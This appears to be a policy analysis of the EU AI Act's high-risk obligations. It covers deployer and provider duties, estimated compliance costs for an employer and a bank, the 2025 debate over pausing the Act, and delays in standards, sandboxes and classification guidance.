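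*Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reprint of the amended text, does not apply this fine to breaches of Article 27 or Article 86. Member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, so the penalty for skipping an impact assessment or refusing an explanation will depend on national law. Each state also decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, although they have more of these duties than most companies. Authorities setting a fine must consider how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional, and whether another authority has already fined the deployer for the same conduct. The last factor matters because careless use of hiring software could easily breach the GDPR too.

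### How a deployer becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's full duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest way for an organisation that uses a high-risk system to become its provider. For example, a staffing agency that offers another company's ranking tool under its own name becomes the provider, although a contract can divide the work differently between the two companies.

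A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. An employer that adjusts the weight of work experience with a built-in slider is not making a substantial modification, because the provider planned for that change. An employer that retrains the model on its own past hiring decisions may be making one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, stresses that AI systems change frequently. The Commission is still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, so for now a buyer who wants to customise a tool should ask the provider in writing whether its assessment covers the change.

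Repurposing raises the hardest questions with general-purpose chatbots because they can do so much. Suppose a company sets up an office chatbot to rank job applicants. If the supplier advertised the chatbot for recruitment, the supplier may already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the company remains a deployer. DLA Piper (2026) notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines such a supplier may be unable to avoid this role by adding an exclusion to its terms of service. If the supplier has clearly and consistently excluded high-risk uses, the company becomes the provider and the supplier doesn't have to help it. If the supplier has neither advertised nor excluded such uses, the company probably still becomes the provider, but the supplier has to help it.

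The case is harder when a recruiter pastes ten CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best three. The Act refers to modifying a system's intended purpose, and it is debatable whether one employee's prompt does that. Companies still have a good reason to forbid it, because if it does count, the firm has put a high-risk system into service without a conformity assessment, and probably without management knowing.

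### A 400-person employer buys a ranking tool

Suppose that in January 2028 a private manufacturer with 400 employees and a works council buys an online tool that ranks job applicants. The tool went on sale that month, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The firm fills 60 vacancies a year and gets 50 applications for each. Three recruiters and a personnel manager will use the tool, and an hour of their time costs €50.

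Before signing, the manager checks that the provider has completed the conformity assessment, that the instructions cover the firm's jobs and languages, and that the firm can access the logs. The firm does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because it is a private company that provides no public service.

Other laws already place many duties on the firm. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for this kind of systematic evaluation, and the AI Act only adds that the firm must use the provider's information when it writes one. The GDPR also requires a privacy notice for applicants and, with narrow exceptions, forbids the firm to let software alone reject people. A 2002 EU directive requires firms of this size to inform and consult employees about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. Some countries go further. In Germany, the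 works council has a say over guidelines for selecting staff, even when AI draws them up. Discrimination law applies whatever method the firm uses.

The AI Act adds requirements for competent overseers, monitoring, incident reports and logs, and a duty to tell applicants about the tool even though a recruiter makes the decision. The table gives a rough estimate of the hours in the first year, and all its figures are assumptions.

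| Task | Hours under other laws | Hours added by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the provider's documents and instructions | 0 | 16 |
| Data protection impact assessment | 30 | 0 |
| Informing and consulting staff | 12 | 3 |
| Writing an oversight procedure and training four people | 0 | 42 |
| Notices to applicants | 5 | 3 |
| Arranging access to logs | 0 | 6 |
| Checking the rankings, one hour per vacancy | 30 | 30 |
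| Reviewing the tool's performance every quarter | 0 | 24 |
| Explaining decisions to 15 applicants, two hours each | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **77** | **154** |

The split of the hour per vacancy is a judgement. Half an hour covers the human involvement that the GDPR already requires, and the other half covers a recorded check on a sample of low-ranked applicants.

The AI Act's share is 154 hours, or about 9% of one employee's working year, and costs €7,700. The Commission's 2021 estimate for human oversight alone was similar, at a tenth of one employee's time and €5,000 to €8,000 a year, although the two estimates include different tasks. In the second year, 84 of the 154 hours would recur.

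Whether this deters a buyer depends on how much time the tool saves. If reading an application takes five minutes, 3,000 applications take 250 hours. If recruiters read only the ten highest-ranked for each vacancy, they need 50 hours and save 200. The two columns add up to 231 hours, so the firm loses time in the first year. From the second year it saves about 86 hours a year, so the tool is still useful, but complying with the AI Act takes up a large part of the time it saves.

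The tool would save a smaller employer with ten vacancies a year about 33 hours, but the AI Act's recurring tasks would take about 34, because the quarterly review takes as long as it does in the larger firm. Such an employer could review the tool less often or keep reading CVs without it.

The number of explanations requested is the least certain figure. If 5% of applicants asked for one, the firm would need 300 hours a year to answer them by hand, more than for everything else in the table. A provider could remove most of that work by building good explanations into its product, which would also make the product easier to sell.

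The firm's plan also has a legal weakness. If recruiters never open the 40 lowest-ranked applications, the software has in practice rejected those people, and the reasoning in the SCHUFA case could make this an automated decision under the GDPR. Spending two minutes on every application would take 100 hours instead of the 60 in the table. The extra 40 hours would be due to the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, and so would not be part of the AI Act's burden.

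If the firm became the provider, for example by building its own ranking tool on a chatbot, it would have to set up a quality management system and document the product. On the 2021 study's figures, this would cost €124,900 to €224,900, at least 16 times the deployer's €7,700. The gap would still be wide even if those figures were several times too high for recruitment software. A firm of this size is therefore better off buying a finished product and not modifying it, which favours established suppliers over in-house experiments.

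### A bank scores consumers for credit

In another example, a bank buys a newly launched scoring system from an outside supplier, again in January 2028. The bank receives 50,000 applications for consumer loans a year and refuses 10,000 of them. Twenty credit officers review borderline cases.

The bank is already much more heavily regulated than the manufacturer. Banking law requires it to govern and document the models it uses for lending. The GDPR requires an impact assessment and restricts automated refusals. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers assessed by automated means the right to an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide an equivalent right, so it should add little for these borrowers.

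Article 26 also eases two duties for banks. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty, and it can keep the logs with the records those rules already require. It still needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Its main new task is the fundamental rights impact assessment.

| Task | Hours under other laws | Hours added by the AI Act |
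|---|---|---|
| Checking the supplier's documents and testing the model | 80 | 20 |
| Data protection impact assessment | 60 | 0 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, including the report to the authority | 0 | 60 |
| Training 20 credit officers for four hours each | 0 | 80 |
| Notices to applicants | 10 | 5 |
| Monthly monitoring of the model, and an incident procedure | 240 | 10 |
| Monthly check by credit officers on a sample of scores | 0 | 60 |
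| Keeping logs | 20 | 5 |
| Explanations and reviews for 200 borrowers, half an hour each | 100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **510** | **240** |

At the same €50 an hour, complying with the AI Act would cost the bank €12,000 in the first year. The Act accounts for about a third of the hours in the table, compared with two thirds for the manufacturer. The work it requires averages 17 seconds for each of the year's loan applications and about three minutes for each job application. The assessment would take 60 hours if the bank can copy a good part of it from the GDPR document. Even if it took three times as long, the cost would be small for a lender of this size. The duties on deployers are therefore unlikely to stop banks from using AI to score borrowers, and probably burden medium-sized firms in otherwise lightly regulated sectors most.

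This holds only for a bank that buys its scoring system. A bank that develops its own is both provider and deployer, so it also needs the technical documentation, data quality checks and conformity assessment. Under the Act, a bank's existing governance meets most of the requirement for a quality management system. That removes much of the largest item in the 2021 estimates, but the bank must still do the work on the model itself.

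The bank also has to decide which of its systems count as credit scoring. Annex III leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, and DLA Piper asks how far that exception goes. A program that only flags forged payslips is probably outside the high-risk group. If the bank uses the program's suspicion score in the lending decision, so that a doubtful applicant gets a smaller loan or none, the program looks more like part of the credit assessment.

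## 2024 and 2025: the case for a pause and the case against it

The high-risk duties could affect adoption in ways besides the direct cost of compliance. A firm may give up a tool because it cannot tell what the law requires, or because the supplier has left the market. But a cautious buyer may only be willing to try AI once the law holds suppliers to certain standards. Both sides used such arguments, all of them predictions, in 2024 and 2025, when a growing number of companies and governments asked the EU to postpone the duties.

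### How the duties could slow adoption

Some of the work takes about as long in a small organisation as in a large one, so the small one spends more time on it per use of the tool. In the earlier example of a manufacturer with a tool that ranks job applicants, the quarterly reviews take 24 hours a year however few vacancies the firm fills. On the same assumptions, an employer must fill at least 14 vacancies a year for the tool to save any time. Without the AI Act, the tool would save time from the first vacancy after the firm had set it up. This would mainly affect small firms, schools and clinics that make few decisions with such tools.

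This threshold depends on how providers design their products. If built-in checks cut the reviews to 8 hours a year, five vacancies would be enough. Small firms also used AI much less than large ones before the Act existed, so the Act can hardly explain that gap, though it could widen it. In a 2024 report for the Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi quoted Eurostat figures for 2023 showing that 30% of large businesses in the EU had adopted AI, but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten employees and counts those with 250 or more as large.

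Doubt about whether a system is high-risk could deter firms that the duties were not meant to cover. Suppose a start-up expects to earn €150,000 from a tool that helps recruiters prepare for interviews, and compliance would cost €200,000 if the tool is high-risk. The start-up would launch the tool if it knew the tool was exempt. If it cannot find out and does not want to risk a fine, it has to assume the tool is high-risk and drop it. Makers of supporting tools for recruitment, lending and education face this problem most often. Helzer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that the Act's definition of high-risk systems was vague and created legal uncertainty even for companies that tried to comply in good faith.

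A pause would not solve this problem by itself, because the start-up would face the same doubt two years later if nobody had used the time to publish clear guidance. Any law that treats some uses more strictly than others has borderline cases, and courts can only settle them once the law applies.

Providers may pass their costs on to customers or keep a product off the EU market. Based on the 2021 study's figures, a supplier of recruitment software without a quality management system would spend roughly €490,000 over five years, or about €97,000 a year, on setting one up, running it and documenting the product. Passing this on would add about €100 to each customer's annual bill if the supplier had 1,000 customers, but almost €2,000 if it had 50. Small suppliers that serve a narrow trade or a language with few speakers are therefore the most likely to withdraw, and their customers might not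 find a replacement. Draghi warned in his report that the overall burden of regulation might lead young technology companies not to operate in the EU at all.

Large suppliers have a strong reason to stay in the EU market, because they can spread the cost of compliance over customers in 27 countries. In 2021 the Commission had also been willing to accept some withdrawals in order to prevent discrimination. The argument that the rules will drive products out of the market is most convincing for useful niche products whose makers cannot afford to prove that they comply.

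Companies that customise an AI system also risk becoming its provider and facing a provider's much higher costs. If the manufacturer's engineers wanted to retrain its ranking tool on the company's own hiring records, its lawyers might forbid the project. They might even forbid staff to adapt any AI, because a general ban is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on Annex III. Medium-sized firms and public bodies would lose most, as they often have a few engineers who can adapt software but no compliance department. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, has a section on how the Act should treat such "fine-tuning".

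A general ban would go much further than the Act. A firm can train a chatbot on its product manuals without becoming the provider of a high-risk system, because answering questions about products is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the rule were dropped and a retrained tool began to mark down women, the original supplier could say that it had never tested that version, and nobody else would have been required to test it.

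Even firms that can afford the duties may put off a purchase until they know more. Once it is running, the manufacturer's tool saves about 86 hours a year, worth €4,300. Suppose replacing it would cost €20,000 if the supplier failed to comply, and the firm expects to know within a year whether it will. Waiting then makes sense if the firm thinks the chance that the supplier will fail to comply is more than about one in five. If thousands of firms make the same calculation, adoption slows even though the duties are cheap. The case for waiting is stronger for firms that sign long contracts or connect AI closely to their other software.

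A pause would help these firms only if they believed the new date would hold. Otherwise they would wait for the next postponement, and suppliers that had already paid to comply would have spent money that their competitors saved.

### How the rules could speed adoption

The Commission's argument that rules build trust applies to cautious buyers and to others who can block a purchase, such as a works council that distrusts software for ranking staff. The gain in trust should be largest where mistakes are serious. But it depends on people noticing enforcement, which had not begun for high-risk systems in 2025. The label "high-risk" might also frighten buyers who had not worried before.

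Rules can also help buyers who cannot judge quality. Suppose a good ranking tool is worth €10,000 to an employer and a bad one is worth nothing. If half the tools on sale are bad and the employer cannot tell them apart, it will pay at most €5,000. A supplier that needs €7,000 for a good tool then leaves the market, and only the bad ones remain. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for a bad used car.

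The AI Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and known limitations in the instructions for use, and authorities can fine a provider that doesn't. Small buyers without technical staff should gain most from this, so the firms most burdened by fixed costs might also benefit most.

It is less clear how far buyers can rely on these documents. The providers of most Annex III systems assess their own products, and the full technical documentation is for the authorities, not customers, so a buyer has to trust that inspectors would catch a dishonest supplier. Private certification could supply similar information without a law, but only about suppliers that chose to pay for it.

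A single European law also saves suppliers from following up to 27 national ones. If each country required its own paperwork at a cost of €10,000, a supplier would spend €270,000 to sell across the EU. Many small suppliers would stay in their home market, and buyers in small countries would have less choice. The size of this benefit depends on what governments would have done without the Act, and some would probably have passed no AI law at all.

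Experience with the GDPR suggests that member states can apply the same EU law differently. According to Draghi's report, the GDPR lets them set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. In its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), the European AI Forum (EAIF) complains that inconsistent guidance from national authorities makes it harder for start-ups to expand across the EU. It asks for a single disclosure that would satisfy the transparency rules of the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's ePrivacy law. That would narrow the rules without delaying them, whereas repealing the AI Act would let each of the 27 member states write its own.

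### Draghi's report and speech

Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote the report on European competitiveness at the request of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists simpler rules, more digitalisation and advanced technology among its suggestions.

In his September 2024 report, Draghi called the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act commendable, but warned that overlaps and inconsistencies between them could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. He wanted the EU to remove the overlaps, simplify the rules, especially for smaller firms, and review its main AI laws regularly, for example every three years. He also wanted it to coordinate the national "sandboxes" in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. These changes would narrow and tidy the rules, but he did not ask for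 a pause. His example from the AI Act in the main volume concerned large general-purpose models, not high-risk systems.

A year later, in a speech in Brussels on 16 September 2025, Draghi went further. He called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and said that the EU should pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*). He gave no end date for the pause. He added that, more broadly, enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment", which means judging AI by the risks it has shown in practice. That would change the basic design of the law, since the Act requires providers to assess high-risk systems before they sell them.

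Draghi offered no evidence about the high-risk duties. His main figure in that part of the speech was for the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. The figure seems to come from a study by the economist Mert Demirer and three colleagues, which Draghi's 2024 report cites. They found that EU companies had cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to comparable US companies.

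This is serious evidence that a digital law can change how firms behave, but it is weak evidence of the size of the AI Act's effect. The GDPR covers nearly every firm that handles personal data, while the high-risk duties cover a limited list of uses. The GDPR also aimed to make firms keep less personal data, so part of the fall in storage may be a success.

Draghi's own evidence also points to other causes of slow adoption. Almost 60% of EU companies in his report named a lack of skills as a major barrier to investment. Venture capitalists invested about $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States. A pause would not change the skills shortage or the funding gap. In the speech, he said that the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications". He also cited a European Investment Bank finding that European firms were taking up advanced technologies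 almost as fast as American ones, though from a lower base.

Draghi's better argument is that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to prescribe good practice in advance. His report warned that rules in this sector can quickly become obsolete. A requirement that suits today's ranking software might make little sense for its replacement. A regulator who responds to actual failures would avoid that mistake.

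But acting after the harm works badly when people do not know that a system has harmed them. An applicant whom the software ranks 38th out of 50 receives only a rejection, and an authority may never find out why unless the provider has built in logging and written documentation beforehand. It is also hard to learn the drawbacks of duties that nobody has to follow. Sandbox tests could show what compliance costs, but not how a whole market reacts.

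### The chief executives' letter

Companies had been asking for a pause for months before Draghi's speech. Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act* reports that dozens of start-ups and investors, including Synthesia and Lovable, called for one in an open letter in June 2025. On 26 June the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called for a halt until all the missing parts of the framework were in place, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

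The letter that drew the most attention came on 3 July. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reported 46 signatories, including executives from Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst, publishes the letter, now with 58 names.

The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, due to start in August 2025, and on those for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026. They wanted the EU to simplify the rules in the meantime, but did not specify in the letter which provisions to change. They accepted that AI needs "simplified and practical regulation" and did not ask for repeal.

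They argued that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU rules endangered both European AI developers and the ability of all industries to use AI on a large scale. They gave no figures and no example of a project that the rules had stopped. The list of names is weak evidence that companies other than AI developers were also worried. It includes likely buyers of high-risk systems, such as the bank BNP Paribas, the insurer Axa and the supermarket chain Carrefour, as well as likely suppliers, such as Philips and the personnel software company Personio. All of them would save money if the duties started later, so their claims need further evidence.

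The letter's strongest argument is that the standards and guidelines were still unfinished. Without them, each provider has to interpret the Act's broad requirements for itself and may have to redo the work later. That justifies giving providers more time. It is a weaker reason to postpone deployers' duties, because an employer can inform its staff and keep logs without a European standard. It also does not explain a pause for general-purpose models, where companies were waiting for a separate code of practice.

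The signatories wanted simplification to benefit large companies as well as small ones. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) had already argued that if a rule is too onerous for small businesses, lawmakers should drop it for large ones too. But the argument about fixed costs supports relief mainly for small firms. A company that receives a million job applications a year pays very little per application for a quarterly review, and a biased tool affects far more people there than at a small firm.

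### Governments that wanted more time

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He planned to raise it with other EU leaders in June 2025. He told the Swedish parliament that he wanted a pause because the Act would take effect "without there being common standards", according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* In July he wrote to von der Leyen asking for a grace period and attention to overlapping rules, MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) reports.

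At a meeting in Luxembourg in June, the Czech deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, also proposed postponing some of the remaining parts of the Act by two years. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*.

In September, Poland made a narrower proposal to suspend fines for high-risk systems for six or 12 months but leave the regulators' other powers in place (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Delay EU AI Act’s penalty regime by six or 12 months*). Draghi wanted to learn about the drawbacks, and this proposal suits that aim better than a pause does, because companies would have to try to comply while authorities watched what went wrong. The objection is that firms that complied would bear the full cost, while others could ignore the duties without risking a fine.

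The requests would have led to very different start dates for Annex III systems, counting from the original date of August 2026.

| Who asked | When the duties would have started |
|---|---|
| Chief executives | August 2028 |
| Czech Republic | August 2028, for the parts it wanted to postpone |
| CCIA Europe | When the missing parts of the framework were in place |
| Draghi | When the drawbacks were better understood |
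| Poland | August 2026, with fines from February or August 2027 |

A start date that depends on the standards gives companies an incentive to delay the law by working slowly, because they help write the standards. MLex reports that this risk came up in the talks between governments. Poland's Dariusz Standerski said that at one extreme, some people feared that duties with a conditional date would never start, while at the other, some thought that a fixed delay of six months would change nothing. A longer fixed delay, such as the chief executives' two years, avoids both problems, but it may postpone the duties for longer than is needed to finish the standards.

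### The Commission's refusal

The Commission rejected the chief executives' request within a day. On 4 July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission had to uphold the deadlines because they were in the Act. It was also planning a service desk to help businesses comply.

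The Commission could propose a pause but could not grant one on its own. Any change to the Act would have to go back through the legislative process, as Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, points out in IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. The Commission had not ruled out proposing a pause. In early June its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission had refused only a general grace period, and only "at this stage".

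In November the Commission did propose a postponement. This gave firms a reason to doubt the next deadline too, since a company that had believed Regnier and hurried to comply by August 2026 would have spent its money more than a year too early.

### The case against reopening the law

On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individual experts published EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) in reply to the calls for delay. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and the other signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, the European Public Service Union and academics such as Karen Yeung and Mireille Hildebrandt. They opposed delaying the Act or reopening its text. They asked the Commission to enforce it in full, to support any proposed change with evidence and a complete impact assessment, and to set up the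 forum that the Act provides for to give civil society a formal say.

The signatories' best evidence was the Commission's proposal earlier in 2025 to simplify the EU's rules on corporate sustainability, which they said had significantly weakened those rules. They also pointed to a European Ombudsman inquiry into how the Commission had prepared that proposal. On this view, even "targeted changes" to the AI Act could grow into much larger cuts once lawmakers reopened the text. This is a good reason to keep an amendment short, but it does not rule out one that changes only the dates.

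The signatories also blamed industry for the late standards and called it "especially regrettable" that companies were using the delay as a reason for a pause. A small software firm with no seat on the standards committees would still have to prepare without the standards, even if the signatories were right about the companies that had seats.

They offered no more figures for their claims about adoption than the chief executives did. They wrote that reopening the law would undermine consumer trust and regulatory certainty, but gave no measure of either. CCIA Europe argued that a pause would instead provide legal certainty. Each claim is plausible for some firms, because a credible new date helps a supplier that has not yet prepared but penalises one that has already paid for compliance.

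Most of these groups, though, did not judge the rules mainly by their effect on adoption. If a ranking tool discriminates, slower adoption is a benefit, and a pause does harm that companies' accounts don't record. During the two-year pause the chief executives asked for, an employer with 3,000 applicants a year could have ranked 6,000 people without meeting the AI Act's requirements on bias checks, oversight and explanations. The GDPR and discrimination law would still have protected those applicants, but many would have had little chance of finding out that they had grounds for a complaint.

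## 2023 to 2026: standards and guidance that came late

The companies that asked for a pause in 2025 were right that the documents meant to explain the high-risk duties were missing. Providers were waiting for harmonised standards on how to meet the requirements, and both they and buyers were waiting for guidelines on which systems the requirements cover. By early December 2026, a year before the duties start for Annex III systems, only one standard had legal effect and the guidelines were still a draft.

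### From "appropriate accuracy" to a test

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Before an engineer can test for that, someone has to choose a measure of accuracy, the data to test on, the result that counts as good enough and the records to keep.

The supplier of a tool that ranks job applicants might collect 1,000 old applications, ask experienced recruiters to mark the 200 suitable ones, and count how many of those the tool puts in its top 300. If it puts 180 there, it finds 90% of suitable applicants and would pass a minimum of 85%. But if the tool found all 100 of the suitable men and only 80 of the 100 suitable women, it would pass only if the minimum applied to the average rather than to each group. The size of the test also matters, because chance alone could easily move the result by four percentage points in either direction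 with 200 suitable applicants, and by eight with 50. A standard can settle such questions in advance, so that two suppliers with equally good tools reach the same verdict.

It probably won't settle all of them. The one finished standard is not specific to any sector, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, the two European bodies that write the AI standards. If the others are equally general, they will apply to both exam marking and surgical robots, and can hardly set one accuracy figure for both. They are more likely to prescribe how a provider must choose, justify and test against a figure, which leaves part of the judgement to the provider.

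Following a standard is voluntary. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply, though the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes this presumption as rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the provider starts from a much stronger position.

A provider with no standard to follow has to devise its own tests and write down why they are sufficient. If an authority later disagrees, the provider may have to withdraw the product.

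Existing international standards can help, but they fit the Act poorly. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares the Act's rules on quality management with ISO 9001, the general standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for organisations that make or use AI. It finds that neither covers a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents or communication with authorities. BSI, the British standards body, sells standards and certification, so it benefits if firms think they need a new standard. The gaps are still plausible, because both ISO standards are older than the Act.

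### Three years for one standard

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021. The Commission asked them for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Lawmakers did not agree on the Act's text until December 2023, so for the first months after the request the committee worked from requirements that could still change. It missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request to match the adopted Act and set a new deadline of August 2025. This was unrealistic because the drafts had yet to go out for public comment, and the committee missed that deadline too.

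CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). That was 18 months after the original deadline.

EN 18286 covers the provider's internal procedures, such as who is responsible for what, how the firm controls changes to a system and what it documents. This is useful because building a quality management system from scratch was the largest item in the 2021 cost estimates. But a firm could follow the standard fully and still not know how accurate its product has to be, so CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it announced that the standard "changes everything".

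The other standards were still in development in October 2026. A draft of the one on risk management was finished in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). In February 2026 the draft had not yet gone out for public comment, and its revised scope was awaiting approval. The standard covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which may help to explain the delay. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that giving the two equal weight makes a risk management system considerably harder to develop. It is much less obvious how to measure a risk to someone's dignity than how to measure the heat of a battery.

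In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. One measure lets a draft go straight to publication if it passes the vote after public comment. Most of the standards now look set to miss that deadline. The quality management draft took about a year from the start of public comment to legal effect. At that pace, the risk management standard would gain legal effect in early 2027 at the earliest, leaving providers of Annex III systems about ten months to apply it.

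The digital rights groups that opposed a pause blamed industry for the delay. Their claim is hard to check because the committee's membership is not public. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission which organisations the committee's experts work for, and the Commission said it had no documents showing this. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

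The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it requests standards, monitors the work and checks the result, but may not write the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen of its staff reviewed every draft, so it should have known how far the drafts were from completion when it set the August deadline. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

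An open process for writing standards may take longer, but the measures to save time may give some groups less say. When a draft standard goes straight to publication, trade unions and small firms lose a last chance to object before it becomes the normal way to comply.

### National authorities and outside assessors

A provider that cannot find an answer in a standard might ask its national authority, if one has been named. The Act's governance chapter has applied since August 2025, but Digital Watch reported in *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) that several member states had still not named the bodies that would enforce the Act early in 2026. Others were further along. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that member states' representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates the Act's application, shared their experience of market surveillance in November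 2026.

Besides the missing inspections, the delay means that suppliers cannot get an official view on doubtful cases in countries without an authority. Suppliers that sell in several countries may also get different answers from the authorities that do exist.

The late standards worsen a separate problem, the shortage of notified bodies. The provider of a biometric system may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write when standards are missing. Some product safety laws have a similar rule. Without standards or common specifications, these providers need an outside assessor. The delay therefore increases the demand for assessments while slow national procedures limit the number of assessors.

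New assessors will not appear quickly, because they have to hire people who can test AI and be designated by national authorities. Experts warned in 2021 that the notified bodies for medical devices lacked the expertise to examine software. The wait for assessors does not delay recruitment or credit scoring software, whose providers assess their own products.

### Sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test schemes that Draghi wanted the EU to coordinate, are meant to help providers while the rules are still unclear. Britain's financial regulator opened the first in 2016 for financial technology, and most EU countries have since copied it for that sector. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one for AI. Lawmakers moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

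Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that companies will find the sandboxes attractive. Taking part is voluntary, and participants have to show an authority products that they may prefer to keep confidential. The authority cannot relax the Act's requirements during the test. Completing the programme also does not give a company the presumption of compliance that it would get from following a cited standard. But authorities may not fine participants under the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

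Sandboxes have had mixed results in finance. Ahern cites studies that link them to more venture capital for financial start-ups, but also a World Bank review in which policymakers disagreed about whether competition had increased. Sandboxes take a lot of staff time and directly help only the firms that get in. Ahern also warns that the 27 member states could each interpret the Act differently, and that companies might shop around for the most lenient authority. The Commission is preparing common rules to limit this, and asked for comments on a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft implementing act to establish AI regulatory sandboxes*.

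A sandbox is most useful while there are no standards, because a supervised test may then be the only way to get an authority's opinion before launch. The new deadline removes much of this benefit. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a six-month test would end in February 2028, two months after the duties for Annex III systems begin.

### The draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk

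The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples. That was six months before the high-risk duties were then due to start. The Commission missed the date, saying it needed more time to work through the comments it had received. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, wrote that it was unclear when the final version would follow. The final version is now expected by the end of 2026 but had not appeared by early December.

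Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), everything a provider publishes about a system, from contracts to advertising, should state the same intended purpose. Three invented cases show how changing that purpose can move a system in or out of the high-risk class.

Suppose a company sells software that records meetings and writes the minutes. Its materials describe only that use, so the software is outside the high-risk list. The marketing department then adds a web page promising that the software can pick out the strongest candidate in job interviews. Advertising helps define a system's intended purpose, so this page makes the software an Annex III system even if its code has not changed. A clause in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment would not help, because the web page promotes that use.

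In the second case, a program predicts how much money a furniture shop will receive late next month, so that the shop can plan its spending. It doesn't assess individual customers, so it is not high-risk. If the provider also sells it for deciding which customers may pay in instalments, it becomes high-risk, because Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness. If the provider limits that use to companies, the program is no longer high-risk, because the Annex III entry covers only natural persons. All three versions could use the same statistical model.

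The third case is a general office assistant whose maker advertises it for every kind of work and does not mention recruitment. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and foreseeable. The maker would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and an employer that ranks applicants with the assistant would remain a deployer. This is better for the employer than a plain reading of Article 25, which would probably make it the provider.

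The makers of such assistants can avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and most of them probably will. The provider's duties would then fall on the employer, as in the earlier chatbot example. The guidelines would reduce doubt in this case but could end some cheap uses of general tools that firms have been trying out.

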